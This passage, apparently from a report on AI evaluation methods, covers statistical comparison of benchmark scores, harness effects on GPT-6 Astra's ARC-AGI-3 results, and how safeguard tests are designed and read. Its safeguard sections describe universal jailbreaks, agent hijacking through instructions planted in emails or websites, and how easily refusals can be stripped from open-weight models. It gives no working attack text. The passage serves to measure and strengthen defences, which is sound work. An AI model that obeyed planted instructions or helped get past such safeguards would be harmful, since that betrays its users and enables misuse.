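With b = 20 and c = 8, this comes to √27.28 / 200, or 2.6 points. The result is now 6 ± 5.1 points, or about 1 to 11, which excludes zero. She would have needed about 700 tasks for each system to get the same precision from two separate samples.

Comparing the result with coin tosses gives a rough check on whether chance could explain it. The 172 tasks on which the systems had the same result don't favour either of them, which leaves 28. If the systems were equally good, each of the 28 would be as likely to go one way as the other. A fair coin tossed 28 times splits 20 to 8 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

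Pairing does not always reduce the margin of error. If A alone had solved 60 tasks and B alone 48, the totals would still be 124 and 112, but the paired margin would be 10.2 points, slightly wider than the unpaired one. A reader who has only the totals can't tell these cases apart, so a useful report includes the result for each task, or at least b and c. In the invented cyber range test, the developer's model completed 62 of 100 exercises and the rival model 55 of 100. Without a record of which exercises each model completed, the 7-point lead has a margin of error of about 14 points.

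The paired formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Twenty questions about the same piece of software are not, so counting them as twenty separate pieces of evidence makes the margin too narrow. The formulas also apply to attack success rates if both sets of safeguards are tested against the same attacks.

The International Network recommends deciding how many tasks a test needs with a power analysis, which estimates beforehand how likely the test is to detect a difference of a given size. If the systems disagree on 14% of tasks, as they do here, and the true difference is 3 points, the evaluator would need about 1,200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 200 tasks she would probably miss it, and she should not report the failure to find a difference as evidence that the systems are equal, or that a new model is no worse than what is already available.

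### The benchmark's own questions and others like them

The margin of 5.1 points depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose A and B are perfectly consistent, so that running the 200 tasks again would produce the same results. A is then better by exactly 6 points on these tasks. The difference is uncertain only for other tasks of the same kind, because another 200 might have suited B better.

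*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800‑3, February 2026) gives these two quantities separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

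A common way to calculate the margin is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), the agency's summary of the work, explains that this gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes chance variation in which questions were chosen. More attempts at each question make both estimates more precise, but only more questions can reduce the uncertainty about questions that aren't in the test.

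Most claims based on benchmarks are about generalised accuracy. A buyer wants to know which model is better at science questions in general, not just at 198 particular ones. Generalising requires assuming that the items resemble a fair sample from some population, and calculating the interval doesn't test that assumption. If the benchmark's makers chose questions that older models got wrong, the wider population is "questions that older models get wrong", and the interval doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

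Keller and colleagues also tried a method that is standard in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM). In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log[ p/(1 − p) ] = ability − difficulty.

The method treats question difficulties as draws from a distribution, which lets it generalize from the test questions to the population they represent. Because it estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the models' results, it uses information that is lost in a simple average.

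The data came from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). When the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) fitted the data well, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from averaging, with narrower intervals. The GLMM requires extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

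The GLMM also revealed patterns in the benchmarks that averages hide. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, some of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They tended to be consistent on repeated attempts at the same table question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. They were less consistent on repeated attempts at the same logical argument. An evaluator who can afford more runs should therefore use relatively more of them for new questions on the tables and for repeated attempts on the arguments.

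NIST's figures support the method for question-and-answer tests with many items. It is less clear whether it works as well for long agent tasks, where a suite may have only a few dozen items and each run is expensive. None of these calculations helps if the two systems were tested in different harnesses, because no margin of error includes the effect of that difference.

### Two scores for GPT‑6 Astra on the same day

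The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, infer the goal, learn how the game responds and plan its moves. The benchmark measures whether the agent finishes and how many actions it takes. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

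At the launch in March, the official leaderboard gave every model the same system prompt and allowed no custom-built harness. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the foundation wanted the benchmark to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built a system around it. Tests with Duke University supported this reasoning: with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

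On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Astra, the foundation published two sets of results for it. Both came from the semi-private games, which the foundation does not release but has to send to model providers during testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter harness (nearest $1,000) |
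|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The *Standard harness* is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider's models. It lets the model write notes and choose which ones to carry forward through a game. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses context-management features that the model's provider designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

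The gap is probably due to memory. In the Standard harness, the model has everything it needs to solve the game, but if it works out a rule and doesn't write the rule in its notes, it has to work it out again. Among the combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both harnesses, runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The harness also mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

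The 62.7% score is the one for comparing Astra with other models under the same minimal conditions. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra can do with the context management that OpenAI built for it, so it belongs in a comparison of systems, with other models using equivalent features from their own providers. The 37.2-point gap between the scores slightly overstates the effect of the harness, because each is the best of six results and the two come from different reasoning levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points.

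News reports nevertheless compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT‑5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. That comparison gives Astra a lead of 92 points, but its lead in the shared harness is 55. Astra is ahead in both cases, and 55 points is still an enormous improvement, but about 37 points of the reported lead came from changing Astra's harness and not Sol's. These figures don't show how far ahead Astra would be if Sol also had a Provider Adapter.

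The comparison at 62.7% has weaknesses too. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit, and the announcement doesn't explain why. If the foundation stopped other models at the cap, Astra had a larger budget than they did. The policy also calls for only one run at each setting. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and one run of each isn't enough to tell whether the difference is real or due to chance.

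OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, who wrote that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra achieved that result with the Provider Adapter. The result is good evidence that the assembled system needs little experience to learn these games, but it doesn't show that Astra would match people in the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

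### When the shared harness favours one system

The Astra case raises a general problem for comparisons between models, because a shared harness may not suit them all equally well. A harness in which models keep their own notes gives an advantage to models that take good notes and a disadvantage to a model whose developer trained it to rely on preserved reasoning. OpenAI suggests using Codex CLI, an open-source harness, as the fixed set-up for comparing coding agents. OpenAI makes Codex CLI, so its models have probably had more practice with it than rival models have. OpenAI also notes that switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, changed both scores and costs on CORE-Bench, another benchmark for agents.

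Ideally, each combination of task and system would have its own harness, but OpenAI concedes that this is impractical. Separate harnesses would also make it hard again to tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the engineering. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels when it ran in a harness built by Nvidia. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points in the Standard harness, but with enough help from engineers, both reach the top of the scale.

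A better remedy is to choose several harnesses in advance and run every system in all of them. Suppose an evaluator uses a neutral harness and one from each developer:

| Harness | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 57% |
| From A's developer | 66% | 52% |
| From B's developer | 55% | 64% |

An evaluator who used only the second harness would have reported that A wins by 14 points, while one who used only the third would have reported that B wins by 9. The winner therefore depends on the harness. If an evaluator had decided beforehand to compare each system's best result, A would win by 66 to 64, but a 2-point lead on 200 tasks is well within the margin of error.

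She also has to decide in advance how to combine the results. Otherwise she could pick the average, the best result or the neutral harness after seeing which of them favours A. Taking the best of several results also overstates a system's performance, because the best one is often partly due to luck. To avoid this, she chooses each system's harness on one set of tasks and reports the score on another, the same method that prevents overfitting in capability tests. She should have the same number of harnesses to choose from for each system.

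Running three harnesses costs three times as much as running one, and someone still has to choose the three. If a small developer has no harness of its own, all three may suit its larger rivals. Using several harnesses shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of harness, though it can't remove all bias.

ARC Prize plans to adopt a version of this remedy by reporting both harnesses on its leaderboard, with each result labelled. A Provider Adapter uses general features that TNW says are available to any developer who uses OpenAI's service, so the complaint about hand-crafted harnesses that work only on games their builders know applies to it much less.

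### Comparing new models with old ones

Comparing models over time is even harder, because the tests change too. METR designed its time-horizon suite for this purpose, with shared tasks, scoring and harnesses. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates success rate to task length, measured by the time people need to complete the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

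According to OpenAI, METR also fits the curve the same way for every model in a batch, and its reusable harnesses include Triframe and ReAct. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite, replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, and published the retested models' results as Time Horizon 1.1.

Testing the old model again on the new suite separates the models' progress from the change in the suite. Suppose an old model had a time horizon of 60 minutes on the old suite, and a new model has one of 75 minutes on the new suite. Comparing those two figures gives an improvement of 25%. If the new suite is harder and the old model manages only 50 minutes on it, the improvement on the same suite is 50%.

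For the same reason, a reader shouldn't compare a figure from before the change with one from after it. Comparable estimates also aren't necessarily good measures of the most each model can do. A model that needs an unusual harness may have a longer time horizon than METR measures with its standard ones. That limitation is reasonable when the aim is a series of comparable results, but a government worried about the most capable attackers would want a separate test with stronger elicitation.

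Scores on some indexes can't be compared across versions. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, then replaced the index the next day with a version that had harder tasks and more private test sets. So a model that scores 58 on the new version may be better than one that scored 61 on the old one.

### What a ranking leaves out

First place shows only that a system beat the others in the test, not how good any of them are. Opus 5.5 leads GDPx although it fails 88% of the tasks. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks, so the test can't rank them there. The International Network recommends comparing scores with a well-established baseline, such as human performance, which would help a reader judge whether 12% is a poor result or a respectable one on very hard tasks. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, so it shows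 how well a system performs as well as where it ranks.

Some scores measure a system only relative to others. TNW reports that Astra gained around 80 Elo points on a test of long knowledge tasks. Elo is a rating system from chess that uses the gap between two ratings to predict who will win. On the usual scale, a system that leads by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests, or about 61% for an 80-point lead. Adding 500 to every rating would leave these predictions unchanged. An 80-point gain therefore means that the new model usually beats the old one, but its work could still be bad.

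Rankings also become unreliable when a benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that the best systems all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. Astra's six scores with the Provider Adapter all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, which leaves a better system almost no room to score higher. If one system solves 198 of 200 tasks and another solves 197, their order depends on a handful of tasks, and a single error in the answer key could reverse it.

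Close ranks in a long table deserve little weight. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so even if all twenty were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would on average produce nine or ten statistically significant differences by chance alone.

Selective reporting adds a bias that a margin of error does not cover. If a system's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be, on average, 2.3 points above the system's true mean. A developer that publishes its own best run next to a rival's single run therefore gains an average of 2.3 points, even if its model is no better.

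Developers can also choose which models to compare their own with. In his blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google's safety report for that model compared it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He finds this clearest in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even if each comparison is accurate, a reader would get too favourable an impression overall.

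The launch figures for Astra drew a similar complaint. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had its score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The score for OpenAI's own Sol on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, apparently because the new figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats a test under different conditions until the number improves.

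The changes are not strong evidence of manipulation. Some of them favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, while these are still changing. But a rival's score that moves by almost ten points within a day is too unstable to support a ranking of models a few points apart. It would help if companies that revise a published score said what changed in the test, as Chen proposes.

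## Safeguards: whether the protections hold against a stated attacker

The result of a safeguard test depends on the attacker as well as the protected system. The same filters might stop nearly every casual attacker but hardly any professionals. A claim that they block 99% of attacks therefore means very little unless the reader knows who carried them out.

An *attacker model* describes the adversary that a test represents. It has four parts:

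- *Skill* is what the attacker knows about language models and about the harmful task itself.
- *Access* is what he can reach. He may have only the public product, or he may have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. If the developer publishes the weights, he can run the model on his own computers.
- *Budget* is his time, money, accounts and number of attempts.
- *Goal* is what he has to obtain before the attack counts as a success. Someone who wants one working piece of malicious software can fail all week and succeed on Friday, while a fraudster who sends thousands of messages a day needs a bypass that keeps working.

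The attackers in this table are invented, but each of them calls for a different test.

| Attacker | Skill and access | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious customer | No training, one account | An evening | An answer that the system should refuse |
| Fraudster | Can follow published instructions, several accounts | A few hundred dollars | A steady supply of convincing messages |
| Expert team | Knows both AI systems and network security | Months of work | A way into one chosen network |
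| Outsider | No account, can only put text where someone else's agent will read it | A few days | That person's passwords |

An outsider can attack through *agent hijacking*, which CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, defines as planting malicious instructions in data that an agent may take in, such as emails or websites. Because the user is the victim, banning misbehaving users does not prevent it.

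### From the requirement to the repair

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, plan the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute expected to update this guidance, but its list of posts up to late October 2026, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes no revised version.

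The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement for the developer. If a usage policy forbids customers to carry out cyber attacks with the model, the matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. UK AISI recommends adding which threat actors the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. A developer might write, for example, "A person with no security training, one paid account and a week to try can't obtain working code for breaking into a company network." A tester could disprove this claim, but not "our model is safe".

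The plan then lists the safeguards, which UK AISI divides into three kinds. *System safeguards* stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. *Access safeguards* keep threat actors from accessing the system. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two effective over time. The principles do not cover protection against theft of the model.

The tester has to know which of these safeguards are on, and the safeguards have to stay the same throughout the test. If the developer exempts her accounts from bans so that she can keep working, her results don't show how well bans work. If the developer repairs a filter halfway through, the attacks before and after the repair test different configurations. A result for one product also may not hold for another built on the same model.

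UK AISI accepts several kinds of evidence for the test itself. In *red-teaming*, people or programs act as attackers against all the safeguards together or against individual ones. A developer can also run a fixed set of harmful requests, which is cheaper and easier to repeat, but the requests don't change when the safeguards block them. UK AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. That seems wise, since a developer's own staff have a commercial reason to stop testing early.

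When an attack gets past the safeguards, the evaluator has to score how harmful the answer is. AISI cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer can be wrong or too technical for the person who asked. To check, the evaluator can compare the answers that the attack produced with those of a similar model without safeguards.

Evidence is mixed on how much an attack degrades a model's answers. The forbidden information that AISI's own experts obtained was roughly as accurate as what an unprotected model of similar capability would have given. However, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in that Chinese model's answers. These results don't conflict, because the attacks and the models both differed. But since the effect varies, an evaluator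 has to score the content of the answers each time.

The developer should decide before the test what it will do if an attack succeeds, such as repairing the filter, restricting access or delaying the product. After a repair, the tester needs to try new attacks as well as the old one, because rerunning the old one shows only that the developer has blocked that attack. New attack methods also appear after release, which is why UK AISI asks for regular reassessment.

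The speed of the repair matters as much as the difficulty of the attack. Suppose an expert finds a way past the safeguards in seven hours. Attackers can then misuse the model until the developer notices and closes the gap, which might take a day or a month. If the model's weights are published, the developer cannot close the gap because it no longer controls the copies.

### Refusals, success rates and expert time

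Evaluators measure the strength of safeguards in three main ways, and people often confuse them.

The *refusal rate on plain requests* is the share of openly harmful requests that the system declines when nobody tries to get around the refusal. It is easy to measure and good for finding gaps. AISI has seen systems answer some malicious requests directly, and those requests need no further testing. But a high refusal rate, like the 20 refusals on the invented cyber range, is weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

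The *attack success rate* measures how often attacks get past the safeguards. It depends on the attacker model and on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts.

The third measure is the time an expert needs to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works on many different harmful requests. This makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. By December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested. Its experts later found one in GPT‑5.5 too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

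If every system fails eventually, safeguards are better compared by how long it takes to find a general bypass. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart by trying to get help with biological misuse from each. An expert bypassed the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

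This is real progress, but it is uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on other recent systems, and that bypasses were often much easier to find outside biology. It attributes these differences mostly to effort, since some companies put more into building and testing their defences, and some use their best defences only on certain systems. Biology may also be easier to protect because fewer legitimate users need the answers that a filter would block.

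The time an expert takes to break a safeguard is a rough measure of its strength, because it also depends on the expert's skill, experience and luck. A fortyfold difference is unlikely to be luck alone, but a difference between seven hours and ten would mean very little. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the result shows that the team would have needed more than 40 hours, not that the safeguard is secure.

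### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose a test finds that 1% of attempts get past the safeguards. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts, each with that chance, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 0.87.

If each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an 87% chance of getting past a protection that holds 99 times out of 100 at least once in 200 attempts. The chance is already about 50% after 69 attempts.

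To keep the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 200 attempts below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. To show this at 95% confidence, an evaluator would need nearly 12,000 attempts without a success.

The developer can instead limit the number of attempts. If monitoring leads to a ban after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 87% to 18%, even though the filters are no better. This is a good reason to test monitoring and bans along with the filters. A ban works only if the attacker can't easily open another account, so the result depends on how many accounts the attacker is assumed to have.

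An attacker's attempts, like repeated attempts at a capability task, may not be independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

### When one layer backs up another

Developers usually combine several safeguards. AISI attributes much of the progress in protecting against biological misuse to additional layers and to general bypasses being found and fixed faster.

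Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and that a request does harm only if it passes both. The chance of this is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If two layers of protection each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of what passes the first, so 1% of all harmful requests get through. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. If the overlap is partial and the second layer misses, for example, 40% of what passes the first, 4% get through.

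Testing each layer separately gives the same results, 10% and 10%, in all of these cases. To find out which case applies, the evaluator has to run the second layer on the requests that the first one missed. The test has to be large, because only about 20 out of 200 harmful requests will reach the second layer.

In practice, two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss some of the same requests, and those are the requests an attacker is looking for. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) notes that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes how to test the components separately and then combine the results. If the developer assumes that the components fail independently but their failures coincide, the combined figure can be ten times too optimistic.

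Even the best-case rate of 1% is per attempt, and at that rate the persistent attacker had an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why most alarms can be false

A filter also makes mistakes about harmless requests. Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
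|---|---|---|---|
| Filter raises an alarm | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Filter lets it pass | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 2% of the alarms are correct (95 of roughly 5,095). The filter rarely flags a harmless request, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one.

The developer would not see this in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. With 1,000 of each, the same filter raises 955 alarms, and 950 of them are correct. The share of correct alarms rises from 2% to more than 99%, although the filter's accuracy on each type of request is unchanged. So a report on a filter should give the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, and calculate the share of correct alarms from a realistic estimate of how common harmful requests are.

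Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. If the service declines to answer, about 5,000 people have to rephrase a question. If it closes the account, the developer loses thousands of innocent customers and removes at most 95 harmful ones.

A second check on the flagged requests greatly reduces false alarms. If a slower and more expensive filter also catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it, and wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless ones, it leaves about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half the alarms are correct. However, the two filters together catch 90% of the harmful requests instead of 95%, because both must now flag a request to raise an alarm. The example assumes that the second filter does well on the same harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged.

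How a developer combines two filters affects which errors they make. Blocking a request when either filter flags it lets fewer harmful requests through but causes more false alarms, and requiring both to flag it does the reverse. These error rates also don't account for an attacker's effort. A filter that catches 95% of plainly worded harmful requests may catch far fewer when someone is trying to get past it.

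### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

Two studies can use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. For a comparison to support a conclusion, the underlying quantities have to be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate has to be a sound measurement of its own quantity (*measurement validity*).

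They offer a medical analogy. It would be unfair to compare the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one. A larger trial would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't make the comparison fairer.

Some studies of attacks compare methods that had different numbers of tries. One reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%, against the same model. But the new method produced 392 responses to each request, and the researchers scored the most promising one. The established method produced only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two percentages therefore don't show that the new method is better, though it may well be.

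An "attack success rate" is usually the share of goals an attacker reaches within however many attempts the researchers allow, so rates based on different numbers of attempts aren't directly comparable. One large study allowed about 50 tries per request for each attack method but only one for the baseline, in which testers simply made the request. When Chouldechova and colleagues allowed the baseline 50 tries on one model, its success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best attack in the original study. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't exactly comparable either, but the advantage of the sophisticated method looks much smaller.

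The choice of requests can also spoil a comparison. The same large study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each type of policy violation. Some of those about adult content were innocuous, such as a request for tips on dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A system gets a high attack success rate for helpfully answering such requests.

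Then there is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues give, attacks succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

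This can happen if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about the two systems. For instance, it might recognise 76% of successes and miscount 16% of failures on the first system, while recognising 90% and miscounting 30% on the second. Its overall accuracy is the same, but the second system looks considerably less safe. If the evaluator has measured both error rates against careful human decisions, she can correct for them:

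α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction gives 50% for both systems, but it needs separate error rates for each, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies rarely report them. These rates can differ in practice. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe responses for a harmful one, which seldom happened with other models.

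Judge errors matter most when safeguards are strong. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of those but also counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, the measured success rate is about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the recorded successes are judge errors, for the same reason that most of the filter's alarms were false.

Much red-teaming avoids these objections because it aims to find examples rather than measure a rate, and one verified example is enough to prove that a bypass exists.

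### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow a hijacker's instructions.

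The comparison meets part of the standard. The requests were openly malicious, so harmless test items aren't a problem, and both groups faced the same technique. Judge errors can't plausibly explain the gap, because if the true rates were equal, the judge's error rates on the two groups would have to add up to at least 86 percentage points.

The figures show that DeepSeek's model was much weaker against one widely known kind of attack. This is a narrower finding than the announcement's language suggests, which includes the Commerce Secretary's remark that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". American developers had probably seen that attack too and prepared for it, so the 8% figure isn't an estimate of how their models would do against an expert with a new one. AISI has found a general bypass in every system it tested, which suggests that they would do much worse. The announcement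 also gives no judge error rates for the different models and doesn't specify which filters surrounded the American ones.

CAISI's later work is better designed for comparing safeguards. In its assessment of GLM‑5.2, published in July 2026, CAISI tried the same 30 public attacks on each model and reported the most effective one for each. This is a fairer comparison than using a single attack, which may happen to work better on one model than on others. CAISI also scored the detail in each answer separately from whether the model complied.

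The American models had the same filters as the versions sold to the public, while CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, as a customer who downloaded them might. This is a fair comparison of the products as people would use them, but it doesn't show whose training produces the more robust model, because some of the difference may come from the American filters.

The results were more mixed than in 2025, and a single label such as "insecure" would describe them poorly. GLM‑5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even under the best public attack, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted an automated search for new ones longer than other open-weight models did,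 though not as long as the American models.

CAISI's evaluation still has weaknesses. It used 30 cyber requests, so even a model that complied with none could have a true compliance rate of nearly 10%. Model graders decided what counted as compliance, and the report doesn't give their error rates for each system. For hijacking, CAISI used one set of tasks to choose the best attack and another to measure it, but the report doesn't describe the same precaution for the cyber requests.

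CAISI calls its safeguard results for open-weight models a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, because anyone who runs such a model themselves can remove its refusals. GLM‑5.2's refusal rate is therefore almost irrelevant against an attacker who knows how to do this.

Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber work. To measure capability, the two institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the result isn't evidence that Kimi K3's safeguards are worse than the American ones.

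### Which attacker the developer should plan for

A developer might reasonably object that expert attacks exaggerate the danger. Very few customers are professional red-teamers with hours to spend and no fear of arrest. If such a person needs seven hours to get past the safeguards, the safeguards may stop practically everyone else, and a headline about a "universal jailbreak" will mislead the public.

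The objection is right about the headline. The remedy, as in capability tests, is to match the budget to the threat and report the result for that attacker. A developer worried about impulsive misuse by ordinary customers can recruit people without special skills, give them an evening, and count how many succeed. If it is worried about organised criminals, giving an expert several days is more suitable. Seven hours is far too little to represent an attack by a government agency, so an expert test can understate the risk as well as overstate it.

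Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, show how a developer could estimate the risk of misuse from the effort needed to evade its safeguards. Their hypothetical developer first uses red-teaming to estimate that effort. It then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", along with evidence about what the system can do and who might misuse it, to calculate how much the safeguards would deter real attackers.

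Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people want a system's help with a serious crime. If getting past the safeguards takes ten minutes, 400 of them might manage it. If it takes seven hours of expert work, perhaps ten have the skill and patience. In the second case the safeguards have prevented most of the harm, even though a red team would truthfully report defeating them.

But using a bypass takes less skill than finding one. If one of the ten publishes his method, most of the 400 can copy it. AISI's ten-minute success used a weakness that was already public. So an expert's result does bear on ordinary risk, and how much depends on how quickly a method spreads and how quickly the developer blocks it. In UK AISI's account of the safety case, the developer keeps estimating the risk after release, for example by paying people who report new bypasses, and changes the safeguards or the terms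 of access if the estimate gets too high.

Finding the numbers is the hard part. Red-teaming can measure the seven hours an expert needed, but nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers or knows how many would give up after an hour. A developer can choose assumptions that make the risk look small, so it should publish them and show how the result changes under more pessimistic ones. Measurements of expert time also go out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces general bypasses against the best-defended systems, and an attacker with such a tool may need much less than seven hours.

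## Release readiness: how the evidence is combined into a decision

A release decision concerns one configuration, the people who will be able to use it, and the level of risk the developer will accept. Changing any of these can change the decision even if every test result stays the same, so no score can measure readiness. A model that finds unknown software flaws may be ready for fifty vetted security teams but not for the public, although its score on a cyber range is the same. Two companies that agree about all the evidence may also decide differently because one tolerates more risk.

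### A simple model of added harm

Suppose N people a year make a serious attempt at some crime. Without the system, each succeeds with probability p₀ by other means. With the system on the market, each gets past its safeguards with probability s. Anyone who gets past them then succeeds at the crime with probability p₁, while anyone they stop goes back to other means and succeeds with probability p₀.

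If H is the average harm per success, the expected harm each year is N × p₀ × H without the system and N × [s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₀] × H with it. The difference is the harm that the release adds:

R = N × s × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

Each factor needs its own kind of evidence, and tests of the model inform only two of the four.

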